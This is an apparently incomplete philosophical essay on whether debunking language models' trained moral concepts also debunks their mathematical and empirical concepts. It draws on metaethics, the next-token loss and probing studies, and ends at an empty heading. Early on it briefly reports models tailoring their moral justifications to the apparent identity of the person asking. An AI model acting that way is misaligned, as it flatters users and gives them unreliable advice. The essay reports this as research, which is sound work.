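# Whether debunking trained moral concepts equally debunks trained mathematical and empirical concepts

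## The parity argument, from evolved beliefs to trained concepts

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it by gradually adjusting the numbers in a large network, called parameters, to improve its performance on a training objective. For most of training, that objective is to accurately predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human writing. Along the way, the model acquires trained concepts, which are internal representations it uses to sort cases and to predict or act. These include concepts of cruelty, addition and gravity, although truth about morals, numbers or physics is not part of the objective.

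*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models gave human-like responses to moral scenarios, and in which larger models came closer to human moral and political values. People have also judged models' moral advice to be at least as good as a professional ethicist's. The review also describes failures in which models endorse an abstract principle but contradict it when judging a concrete case, or tailor their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

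Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist might cite a model's concept of wrongness as slight evidence that wrongness is a real property. The obvious reply is that the model would have learned the concept from human writing whether or not anything is really wrong. This is a debunking argument, which takes away a belief's justification by explaining the belief's origin without assuming that the belief is true. The parity claim, made in response, is that if training debunks a model's moral concepts, it also debunks the model's mathematical and empirical concepts, which hardly anyone wants to accept. Both arguments come from an older debate about evolution and human beliefs.

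### How debunking works

Clarke-Doane gives an everyday example in *Debunking Arguments*. Someone tells you about a new species of bird, and you believe it. Then you learn that your informant is a pathological liar and told you about the bird for that reason. You now have no grounds for your belief, though the bird may still exist, since a liar can be right by accident.

Epistemologists call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that a belief is false. If an ornithologist had searched the forest and found no such bird, that would rebut the belief. Debunking arguments are undercutting defeaters, so at most they leave a person agnostic, and new evidence could restore the belief.

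To discredit a belief, a debunker needs a causal explanation of it that would work just as well if the belief were false. Your belief that it is raining has a causal explanation, but that explanation includes the rain, so it does not discredit the belief.

### Street, Joyce and the huge coincidence

Debunkers argue that natural selection supplies such an explanation for moral beliefs. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgments that people make across times and cultures: that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return kindness. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on cruder motivational tendencies, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help a partner who has groomed it, rather than on finished moral judgments. Those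 tendencies later shaped what people concluded on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views on infanticide would presumably be different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and her argument is conditional on their rough outline being correct.

The realist now has to say how these selective pressures relate to the moral truth. One option is to deny any relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat. You might land there, but only by luck. Street thinks reflection can't fix this, because we test moral judgments against other moral judgments. If selection distorted all the judgments we started with, it also distorted the ones we use to test the rest.

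The realist's other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the adaptive link account, on which moral judgments helped our ancestors simply by getting them to behave in ways that left more offspring. Street prefers the rival partly because it is simpler, since it needs no independent moral truths. It is also clearer about the mechanism. Noticing a fire or a predator obviously helps an animal survive, but nobody has explained how noticing an irreducible moral fact would. Finally, the rival accounts for tendencies that many of us now reject, such as favouring the in-group, which a capacity for grasping moral truth would hardly predict. The fire and predator examples matter for parity because they exempt at least some empirical beliefs from the debunking argument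 from the start.

Richard Joyce's version of the debunking argument, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), is about where our concepts come from. *Debunking Concepts* (Queloz 2023) recounts his thought experiment, in which a pill gives people the concept of Napoleon and a disposition to form beliefs about him. If you learned that you had the concept only because someone once slipped you the pill, you should suspend every belief that implies Napoleon's existence until you find independent evidence. Joyce thinks natural selection gave us the concepts of obligation, desert and fairness in a similar way, and he recommends the same agnosticism about them.

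According to Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Joyce and Street both hold that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Joyce suspends the beliefs, while Street gives up realism because she finds wholesale scepticism about value far-fetched. Clarke-Doane objects that debunking elsewhere does not lead us to reject realism. When you find out that the person who told you about a bird is a liar, you drop your beliefs about the bird, but you do not conclude that facts about birds depend on what people believe. The objection is right about debunking alone. But Street's argument counts against realism only with the further premise that our value judgments are not mostly mistaken, and nobody has reason to insist on a similar premise about the bird.

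The evolutionary story itself can also be challenged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that people might hold some moral beliefs, such as the belief in equal human dignity, because they grasped a moral truth. Assuming that selection and culture explain everything rules this out from the start. Street's point about contaminated tools offers a partial answer, but it works only if selection distorted the whole starting stock of evaluative judgments.

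The most promising account of why an explanation that leaves out moral truth would undercut our moral beliefs uses a principle of Hartry Field's, which Clarke-Doane quotes. It holds that we lose our support for a theory if our being right about its subject would seem to be "a huge coincidence". If selection shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true, their being right looks like such a coincidence. But Field, a philosopher of mathematics, developed this worry about beliefs in mathematical objects, so the case against moral beliefs relies on a principle originally directed at mathematical ones.

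### Companions in guilt

J. L. Mackie, who held that moral judgments are systematically mistaken, advised opponents in 1977 to look for "companions in guilt". A companions-in-guilt argument does not dispute the sceptic's premises, but shows that they would equally undermine some other kind of belief that we have good reason to keep. In a toy example from Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the strategy, someone infers from persistent moral disagreement that there are no moral facts. But young-earth creationists and geologists disagree just as persistently about the age of the earth, and neither side doubts that the earth has an age.

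Hallvard Lillehammer distinguishes two main forms of the strategy. In an argument by analogy, the companion shares the feature that supposedly discredits moral belief, as in the toy example. In an argument by entailment, the companion depends on morality, so rejecting morality means rejecting the companion too. Some philosophers hold, for instance, that ordinary scientific practice presupposes moral facts. Lillehammer remarks, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that companions by entailment are also companions by analogy, but not the reverse.

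Cowie, in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, sets two tests for any argument of this kind. Companionship is whether the other kind of belief shares the feature said to make moral beliefs suspect, and costliness is how bad it would be to give that other kind of belief up. Both can be matters of degree. Aesthetic judgment may closely resemble moral judgment and still make a poor companion, because many moral sceptics would readily give it up. Giving up judgments about what we have reason to believe would be worse, and *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes an appeal to them as a common response to Street. Giving up mathematics would be very bad, and Joyce accepted that an argument that also undermined the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 would have refuted itself.

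Cowie acknowledges that the method has limits. It shows that something is wrong with the sceptic's argument without identifying the fault, and it doesn't explain how anyone comes to know moral truths. It can also be used to support wider scepticism. Suppose both sides agree that if moral beliefs are undermined, mathematical beliefs are too. Someone who is sure of mathematics can infer that the case against morality is faulty, but a sufficiently stubborn sceptic who is sure of that case can give up mathematics too. Both inferences are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether the sceptic's premises or the mathematics is more credible.

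### The argument about trained models

A search for a published statement of the trained-model version turned up none. The premises below adapt the debate about human beliefs:

1. A language model acquired its moral concepts, and its dispositions to apply them, through training on an objective such as next-token prediction.
2. We can explain why training produced those concepts and dispositions without assuming that any moral claim is true. It is enough that people write about right and wrong in regular ways.
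3. If we can explain a set of judgments without assuming that they are true, then, given realism about their subject, it would be a huge coincidence if they were mostly true.
4. If it would be a huge coincidence for a set of judgments to be mostly true, then learning this undercuts them.
5. So, given moral realism, what we know about training undercuts the model's moral judgments, and the model's possession of moral concepts is no evidence that those concepts pick out real moral properties.

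The second premise depends heavily on the human debate. If people came to see that slavery is wrong partly because it is wrong, and then wrote that it is, moral truth is part of the full explanation of the model's concept, through their writing. To rule this out, a debunker also needs something like Street's argument about the writers.

The third premise looks too strong. Tomorrow's sunrise does not help explain why you expect it, yet it is no coincidence that you are right, because the earth's rotation explains both the sunrise and the past mornings from which you learned to expect it. A debunker can repair the premise by adding that nothing else connects the judgments with the facts. The debunker then has to show that this is true of moral judgments but not of mathematical and empirical ones.

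Street's argument targets beliefs that we ourselves hold and reason from. The argument about trained concepts instead gives us a reason to stop relying on a model as a source, which is the role the informant had in the bird case. We could accept this conclusion and keep all our own moral beliefs, provided that we had other grounds for them. The argument also does not depend on whether a model has beliefs in the full human sense.

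The same argument can be made with "arithmetical" in place of "moral" throughout. The training objective contains no term for arithmetical truth either. People write "7 + 5 = 12" far more often than "7 + 5 = 13", and a program learning to predict text can use that regularity whatever made people write it. If premises 2 to 4 debunk the model's moral concepts, they seem to debunk its concept of addition in the same way, and then its concepts of mass and cause. This is the parity claim. It is a companions-in-guilt argument by analogy, in which the shared feature is that the concepts all come from one training objective.

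Cowie's companionship test may give different results for arithmetic and for physics. Clarke-Doane notes in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that electrons and the earth's crust have physical effects that our senses can detect, whereas we have no such physical relation to sets. People who wrote about rocks had usually seen some, so a causal chain runs from rocks, through that writing, to a model trained on it. We can't give quite the same account of numbers. The debunker could therefore fail to distinguish morals from arithmetic but still distinguish them from physics, or the reverse.

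The parity argument relies on the idea that debunking mathematical concepts along with moral ones would be too drastic to accept. That idea is less convincing for models than for humans, because people can stop trusting a model's arithmetic and still do sums themselves. A debunker might therefore accept both conclusions and treat all of a model's output as an echo of its training text. This position is hard to defend because models' sums so often turn out right when someone checks them, including sums that appear nowhere in the training text. An argument that implies this success is a huge coincidence is probably mistaken.

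### What exactly the argument would debunk

A concept by itself is neither true nor false. Queloz makes this point about concepts in general, and it applies to trained ones too. A person or program using the concept of wrongness makes a claim only by applying it to something, such as lying or theft. To debunk a concept on grounds of truth, one has to find a claim that its use presupposes, usually that something fits the concept. The concept of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, failed because no such substance exists.

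A concept can also apply to real things and still classify them badly. Queloz imagines children who grow up partly in virtual reality and learn concepts there that fit physical objects poorly. A model that learned about the world mainly from text is in a somewhat similar position.

For moral concepts, the most likely danger seems to be a third outcome, in which a model's concept of wrongness picks out whatever the writers of its training text tended to condemn. That property is real, so the concept is not empty, but it is not the property that moral realists believe in. Researchers can look for such concepts with a probe, a simple classifier that they fit to a model's internal activations to test whether these encode some distinction. But if the writers condemned the same acts that are in fact wrong, a probe that separated wrong acts from permissible ones would not show which of the two properties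 the model's concept picks out.

Debunking a model's concept is different from debunking the judgments the model makes with it. A model might have a concept that picks out real wrongness and misapply it half the time, as a student can know what a prime number is and still call 91 prime. Debunking the concept is even further from refuting realism about the subject. Even if every step of the numbered argument is sound, there may be moral facts about which a language model's output gives us no evidence.

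*Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (Clarke-Doane, 2015) separates two demands that debunkers and their critics also dispute. The first, the justificatory challenge, is the demand for an argument for our beliefs about a subject. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine met it for much of mathematics by arguing that our best explanations of what we observe use mathematics.

The reliability challenge is the demand to explain why our beliefs about a subject tend to be true. A successful explanation must show how the beliefs come to match the facts other than by coincidence.

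The numbered argument is based on the second demand, and answering the first may not answer the second. Physicists' need for arithmetic is a good reason to believe in arithmetic, but it does not explain how a brain, or a set of trained parameters, came to match the facts about numbers.

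## What a next-token objective rewards in moral, arithmetical and physical text

Any account of how trained parameters come to match arithmetical, physical or moral facts has to start with the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, that quantity is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text.

### The loss and its minimum

Take a single prompt, such as "7 + 5 =". Let $p(x)$ be the share of cases in which the corpus (the whole body of training text) continues this prompt with the token $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to $x$. The loss on this prompt is

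$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 q(x).$$

When the corpus continues with $x$, the model's loss is $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, where $q(x)$ is the probability the model gave $x$. The loss is small if that probability was high and large if it was low. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes the average loss as the number of bits needed, on average, to encode samples from $p$ with a code built for $q$.

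A little algebra splits the loss in two:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The first sum depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Neither sum has a term for whether a continuation is true.

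Suppose the corpus completes "7 + 5 =" with 12 in 98% of cases and with 13 in the other 2%. A model that copies these frequencies has a loss of

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.029 + 0.113 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

A model that puts 99.99% on the true answer and 0.01% on 13 has a loss of

$$-0.98\log_2 0.9999 - 0.02\log_2 0.0001 \approx 0.0001 + 0.266 \approx 0.27 \text{ bits}.$$

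The more truthful model has almost twice the loss. Its loss is slightly lower each time the corpus has 12, but each 13 adds 13.3 bits instead of 5.6. A model that gave 13 no probability would have an infinite loss.

The calculation is the same if the prompt is "Keeping slaves is" and the two answers are "wrong" and "permissible". If we also reverse the frequencies, the best predictor puts 98% on "permissible", just as it would put 98% on 13 if people wrote 13 that often. So the objective's lack of a term for truth cannot by itself single out the moral concepts.

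Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a program answering every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood but fails at the task of pre-training, which is to approximate the distribution of text. They also prove that a well-trained model should be expected to make certain kinds of error even if every sentence in its corpus is true.

In a real corpus, unlike in the example so far, the frequency of 13s depends on context. Suppose 4% of the sums occur in pupils' homework, where half the answers are 13, and the rest occur in text that always has 12. A model that can recognise homework then has an average loss of 0.04 bits, because it is uncertain only in those 4% of cases. To do this well across many sums, it needs to work out both the right answer and how likely the writer is to get it wrong. So truth can be useful for prediction even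 though the objective does not reward it directly, and a good predictor may have a concept of the correct sum while still predicting 13 for some writers.

### Why training produces general rules

A network can predict common sums by copying frequencies, but this doesn't help with sums that nobody has written. There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, and a table of the answers would need about 11 bits per entry, or 11 million bits in total. The method that children learn, adding column by column and carrying, fits in a few lines and covers every case. A network has a limited number of parameters and much else to predict, and it can lower its loss with fewer parameters by using something like this method instead of the table. Researchers have traced circuits for addition inside trained models.

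The compression argument starts from the fact that the loss is the length of a code, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. Under the minimum description length principle from statistics, the best theory is the one that minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data encoded with its help. A rule is therefore worth storing when it saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to state. Some facts have no such rule. In an example from Kalai and Nachum's group, if 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

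Compression might favour truth because truths are more consistent with one another than errors are. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours truth in this way. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model assigned to it and to every incorrect solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

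When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, and finds no preference for the truth. When he made the coherent false solutions four times as common as the correct ones, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. In a similar test with Wikipedia paragraphs, he swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models did not favour the original.

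The preference for truth over random error is modest, and on the main corpus it did not appear in the smaller models. Models also showed some preference for truth over one false rule of a different design, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He has also withdrawn his earlier claim that compression was responsible for the preference. If it were, the preference should have been stronger against false rules that took more information to store, but the score stayed flat when he varied this. The score instead depended on whether the model could learn to predict which false answer would appear. His largest models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the compression argument, namely that training filters out some error that a model cannot predict and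 mostly leaves in error that it can.

People make different sorts of mistakes in different subjects, which matters for the parity claim. Many addition errors are scattered, although pupils who forget to carry all go wrong in the same way. Mistakes about physics are more often systematic. For centuries, learned writers agreed that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight. If there are moral truths, moral mistakes have been at least as systematic. Defenders of slavery shared premises, cited one another and reached predictable verdicts. Two societies with opposite and equally consistent views on slavery cannot both be right, so on any realist view at least one of them produced a coherent body of moral error. Next-token training would learn that error as readily as a coherent body of truth.

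A debunker can therefore claim a real difference between a model's arithmetic and its ethics. But the difference comes from the training text rather than the next-token objective, and it doesn't put moral concepts in a class of their own. They are closer to the physical concepts a model would learn from texts written in a period when physics was bad.

### What the shortest rule behind moral text would be

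Suppose a model finds a compact rule behind the moral judgments in its corpus. The rule could describe what is right and wrong, or what people judge to be right and wrong. Because the corpus records judgments, a rule of judgments will always fit it at least as well. A rule of right and wrong could still offer the better trade-off between fit and length if it were much shorter and people's judgments departed from it only in small, scattered ways.

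The best account of what people write after an equals sign seems to consist mostly of the rules of addition, with a small correction for people's mistakes. A model that learns to predict this text has therefore more or less learned to add.

Whether next-token prediction rewards learning the moral truth depends on what that truth is. Suppose it is classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most total well-being. That rule is short, but most writers think it wrong to kill one healthy patient to save five with the organs, believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and eat meat. A program that predicted their verdicts by adding up well-being would need a long, systematic list of corrections, and would do better to learn the writers' own standards directly. Now suppose the moral truth is close to common sense, with its familiar prohibitions on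 cruelty, theft and broken promises and its familiar exceptions. Then what people judge wrong would match what is wrong in most cases, and a model that had learned only people's judgments would still have a concept that fitted the truth fairly well. Whether it does fit depends on how close the writers came to the moral truth, which is what Street and her realist opponents disagree about.

Disagreement among writers gives a further advantage to the rule of judgments. A corpus holds sermons, manifestos and advice columns from many places and centuries, so a good predictor has to give different verdicts for different authors. The most compact way to do this may be to learn a common core and adjust it for who is writing. A realist could take the core to be the part that people got right. Street could answer that natural selection would be expected to produce core attitudes such as care for one's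 children and gratitude for kindness. Compression would lead a model to learn the core whichever explanation is correct.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a system trained to predict people's ethical judgments about everyday situations. The target of that training was clearly people's judgments rather than moral truth itself. The target of a next-token objective is less obvious, but for moral text it is nearly the same, except that it also includes what people write without believing it.

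### From fact to writer to text to model

If facts influence a pre-trained model at all, they do so along a chain. A fact affects some people, those people write, and the developers train a model on the writing. The text screens the fact off from the model: once we know what the text is and how the training works, learning the fact tells us nothing more about which model will result. In symbols,

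$$P(\text{model} \mid \text{text}, \text{fact}) = P(\text{model} \mid \text{text}).$$

Two worlds with the same corpus and training procedure would yield the same model, even if lead melted at a different temperature in each. During pre-training, the world affects the model only through the corpus. Later training on human approval or checkable answers adds other ways for the world to affect it.

Experiments with false documents illustrate the screening for empirical claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models trained on documents asserting a false claim represented it more like known truths than like known falsehoods, at least as measured by truth probes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, note that implanted beliefs stay brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. But that resistance also comes from text,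 presumably the large amount of other text that conflicts with the implanted beliefs.

The debunking argument looks plausible because of screening, where one explanation makes another unnecessary. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which is about whether language models have minds, sorts arguments that appeal to training into two types. In an exclusion argument, the model's kind of training history rules out the disputed property. In a superfluity argument, training fully explains the behaviour, so the behaviour gives us no reason to posit anything further. For example, a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences will describe experiences whether or not it has any. The argument against trained moral concepts is a superfluity argument, because the corpus and training together explain the model's concept of wrongness, and wrongness itself seems to add nothing to that explanation.

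A model's corpus and training explain its concept of lead as well as its moral concepts, so that explanation alone gives no reason to debunk only the moral ones. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) holds that even if moral realism is true, nobody can benchmark a model's ethics with current methods, because its training examples are distributed differently from the states of the real world. This argument runs into the same difficulty, since the mismatch also exists for chemistry, where we benchmark models all the time. To treat moral concepts differently, a debunker has to show that moral facts, unlike chemical ones, do not help to explain the text in the corpus.

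The training loss is the same for moral, arithmetical and physical text, but these kinds of text differ in how reliably they record their writers' beliefs. People have little reason to write down a sum they don't believe, and teachers and accountants correct mistakes. Most writing about physics, fiction aside, is also sincere. People use moral language to persuade, to shame and to look good as well as to record beliefs, so a corpus is probably a poorer record of what its writers believed about right and wrong than of what they believed about sums. This makes a model's moral concepts a less reliable guide to human opinion, but this is little evidence about whether human opinion is a guide to moral truth.

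Most of the dispute is about how facts influence the people who write about them. In physics, this influence is largely causal. If the moon were lighter, sailors would have recorded smaller tides and the almanacs would contain different figures. Whether a model trained on such records would learn about the force behind them or only the pattern is a separate question. The number 12 does not affect anyone's senses in this way, but a shopkeeper who thinks that 7 + 5 is 13 will keep finding one box fewer on the shelf than the ledger lists, and will eventually correct the ledger. Philosophers disagree about whether the arithmetical fact explains this correction or the boxes alone do.

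The standard argument that moral facts explain nothing comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* retell his example, in which you see some hoodlums burning a cat and think this is wrong. To explain why you think so, we need only mention that you believe cruelty to animals is wrong. We don't have to suppose that it really is wrong. Harman contrasts you with a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of what the physicist saw includes the proton.

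Nicholas Sturgeon, a defender of moral realism, replied with a test, which a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would still have been true if the assumption had been false. On this reading, moral facts pass the test, because you would not have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong. It would have to have been a different sort of act, say one without the gratuitous cruelty, and then you would not have condemned it. Likewise, if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of millions.

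We could also read Harman's test as holding the act fixed, including its cruelty, and supposing that our moral assumptions are wildly mistaken, so that burning cats is fine. You would still have condemned it. But a physicist whose theory was wildly mistaken, in a world where vapor trails had nothing to do with protons, would also have gone on "observing" protons. Moral and physical facts both fail this version of the test, so Nicholas Sturgeon concludes that Harman has found no special problem for ethics. His reply is in effect a parity argument, decades older than language models.

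A debunker does better to concede the example of the cat and argue that, on the first reading, the cruelty explains your judgment. Wrongness enters the explanation only because we assume that cruelty is wrong, and the debunker wants to know where that assumption came from. The force of this objection depends on the kind of realism at stake. Some realists hold that wrongness consists in natural features of acts, such as the suffering they cause. People see suffering and write about it, so on this view the chain from moral fact to text is as good as the one for tides. Historians can then mean it literally when they claim, in an example from *Moral Explanations*, that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise. Other realists hold that wrongness is a further property that an act has because of its cruelty and the suffering it causes. That property has no obvious effect on anyone, so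 it is in much the same position as the number 12.

### Moral concepts inside trained models

Two studies from 2026 also look directly at what training produces. Both start from Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory that moral judgment draws on distinct concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models, which have had only pre-training. For each of five moral foundations, the researchers averaged a model's internal activations over about 200 short scenarios, then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in activation space. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled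 posts lay measurably further along the matching direction than a baseline of merely conventional matters. Since the base models already had this structure, it must have come from predicting text, and later training only modified it. The separation was sometimes slight, however. The researchers report scores above 0.55 in every case, which is a low bar on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

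They also added multiples of a direction to a model's activations, and its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. So the directions affect what the models do, and are not just patterns an observer can detect.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how such directions relate to one another. He fitted six probes, one per foundation, to small open models from the OLMo family, using 32 pairs of sentences for each probe, with one moral sentence and one matched neutral sentence in each pair. He compared the probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the main model, the average cosine between moral probes was 0.26. The average was 0.013 between six non-moral probes built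 the same way for properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component, while the non-moral ones share almost nothing.

This structure appears early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.18 after 1,000 steps, 0.31 after 2,000 and 0.34 after 5,000, then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000. The probes' accuracy lagged, and was still only 87% at step 2,000. Reblitz-Richardson did not find the grouping that the psychological theory predicts, in which care, fairness and liberty are separate from loyalty, authority and sanctity. With only six foundations, though, his test had little chance of detecting it.

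He points out that the common component might be emotional charge rather than anything moral, since moral sentences tend to be emotive and he did not control for that. All his models come from one family. He also deleted individual directions, but without the controls needed to show that the effects were specific to those directions. More importantly for the debunking debate, his probes separate sentences with moral content from sentences without it, so a probe for care can be perfectly accurate without distinguishing kind acts from cruel ones. This is evidence of a concept of moral subject matter, but not of a concept of wrongness.

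Even if a probe did separate wrong acts from permissible ones, it would not show what the model represents. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that researchers have known for years that a probe can be accurate without detecting the property it is named after. The problem is acute here because people labelled the Reddit posts, so the probe would agree with the labels just as often if the model represented only what people judge to be wrong.

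One way to distinguish the two is to look at cases on which people disagree. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on uncontroversial material, without telling the model whom to imitate. The probes were about 99% accurate at telling acceptable from unacceptable actions, and 94–99% accurate at telling true from false statements. The researchers then instructed the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to contested items. For moral stances that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal instruction and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

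On these questions, the moral probes seem to measure something like "acceptable according to the person I am imitating". A debunker can cite this as support, and can add that the two instructions agree on uncontroversial cases only because liberals and conservatives do. But the truth probes shifted too. Under the conservative instruction, they classified most contested factual claims that liberals endorse as more likely false than true. If the shift in the moral probes shows that the model's concept of wrongness is only a concept of what people judge wrong, the shift in the truth probes equally supports the same conclusion about its concept of truth.

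Settled facts behave differently. Benjamin Sturgeon's group trained a large model to play historical characters and scored claims that were believed in the character's day but are now known to be false. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the training raised these claims by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character almost all the time. The two studies used different models, characters and methods, so they are hard to compare exactly. Together, though, they suggest that a representation shifts with the speaker because the matter is contested in the text, not because it is moral. The judgment that lying to get out of work is wrong stayed put, much as settled facts did.

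Krestnikov could write a corpus full of false sums and check whether his models learned the true rule or the written one, because he knew the correct answers independently of the corpus. To run the same experiment on a model's concept of wrongness, someone would have to know which moral judgments are mistaken before writing a corpus of them.

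## Whether explaining a belief in arithmetic requires arithmetic to be true

Many debunkers think arithmetic escapes their argument, and Joyce explains why in *The Evolution of Morality*. Natural selection may have given humans an inborn faculty for simple sums, but Joyce thinks we have no idea how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors to reproduce unless 1 + 1 really is 2. Moral beliefs seem different, because if parents believe they owe their children care, the children get fed whether or not the obligation is real. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs work even if there are no moral facts, but he, Roger Crisp and Street all deny that the same reasoning debunks mathematics.

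A debunker needs this kind of asymmetry. If we can explain moral judgments without assuming that any of them is true, but can't explain arithmetical judgments that way, the parity claim is false.

### The two lions

Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, addresses this question with an example. Two of our ancestors are behind some bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. The ancestor who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 expects two lions and stays put. The other believes that 1 + 1 = 0, expects no lions, walks out and is eaten. One apparent explanation is that the first ancestor survived because 1 + 1 really is 2.

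Taken literally, though, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers. It means that the addition function, applied to the number 1 and itself, yields the number 2. The fact that matters to someone behind a bush is about lions. If exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right, and no lion is in both places, then exactly two lions are on the left or the right. We can define "exactly one" and "exactly two" without mentioning numbers. For example, there is exactly one lion on the left if some lion is there and any lion there is that same lion.

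In symbols, let $Lx$ mean that $x$ is a lion on the left and $Rx$ that $x$ is a lion on the right. Read $\exists x$ as "there is something, $x$, such that", $\forall z$ as "for everything, $z$", $\wedge$ as "and", $\vee$ as "or", $\neg$ as "it is not the case that" and $\to$ as "if … then". The fact about lions is then

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big[\exists x(Lx \wedge \forall z(Lz \to z=x)) \wedge \exists x(Rx \wedge \forall z(Rz \to z=x)) \wedge \neg\exists x(Lx \wedge Rx)\big]\\
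&\to \exists x\exists y\big[(Lx \vee Rx) \wedge (Ly \vee Ry) \wedge x\neq y \wedge \forall z((Lz \vee Rz) \to (z=x \vee z=y))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

This is a truth of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "some thing", "every thing" and "the same thing". To prove it, let $a$ be the lion on the left and $b$ the lion on the right. No lion is in both places, so $a$ and $b$ are different lions, and any lion in either place is $a$ or $b$. The proof uses no facts about numbers or lions.

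If there were no numbers, as nominalists believe, there would still be a lion on each side, and it would still be a bad idea to walk out. If numbers existed but 1 + 1 were 0, if that is conceivable, the lions would have eaten the ancestor whose belief about numbers was true. Clarke-Doane concludes that we can explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful without assuming that it is true, just as debunkers do with moral beliefs.

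Joyce has replied that an explanation using first-order logic still presupposes that our ancestors' arithmetical beliefs were true. Clarke-Doane does not see how it could, since arithmetical truths are not truths of first-order logic. For example, first-order logic allows for a world with only one thing in it, while arithmetic requires at least two things to exist, the numbers 1 and 2. Perhaps Joyce means that our ancestors only had beliefs about lions, berries and so on, and used "two" as an adjective. In that case their beliefs were true, but they were not the beliefs about numbers that mathematical realists defend.

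Leng's *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* helps Joyce more, by denying that we can coherently imagine 1 + 1 being 0 while the logical truths about lions stay the same. Hume's Principle holds that the number of Fs is the number of Gs exactly when we can pair the Fs with the Gs and have none left over. Leng argues that nothing could count as the numbers unless it satisfied this principle. Together with the usual definitions of 1, 2 and +, the principle lets us derive 1 + 1 = 2 from the logical truths about lions. So if 1 + 1 were 0, one lion and another lion would make no lions, and there would be no advantage in expecting two.

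This argument does not rule out a world with no numbers, although Leng thinks a realist can refuse to grant that such a world makes sense. Leng also thinks that a similar argument protects moral realism, because our moral concepts imply that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect. But Leng concedes that morality has no counterpart to Hume's Principle that matches particular moral facts to particular natural ones. I expect a debunker to use this concession. Someone who denied that a lion and another lion are two lions would not understand the word "two", whereas people who disagree about infanticide can both understand the word "wrong". Leng also notes that the argument does not answer forms of debunking that don't rely on imagining the facts being different.

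### What explains the general advantage?

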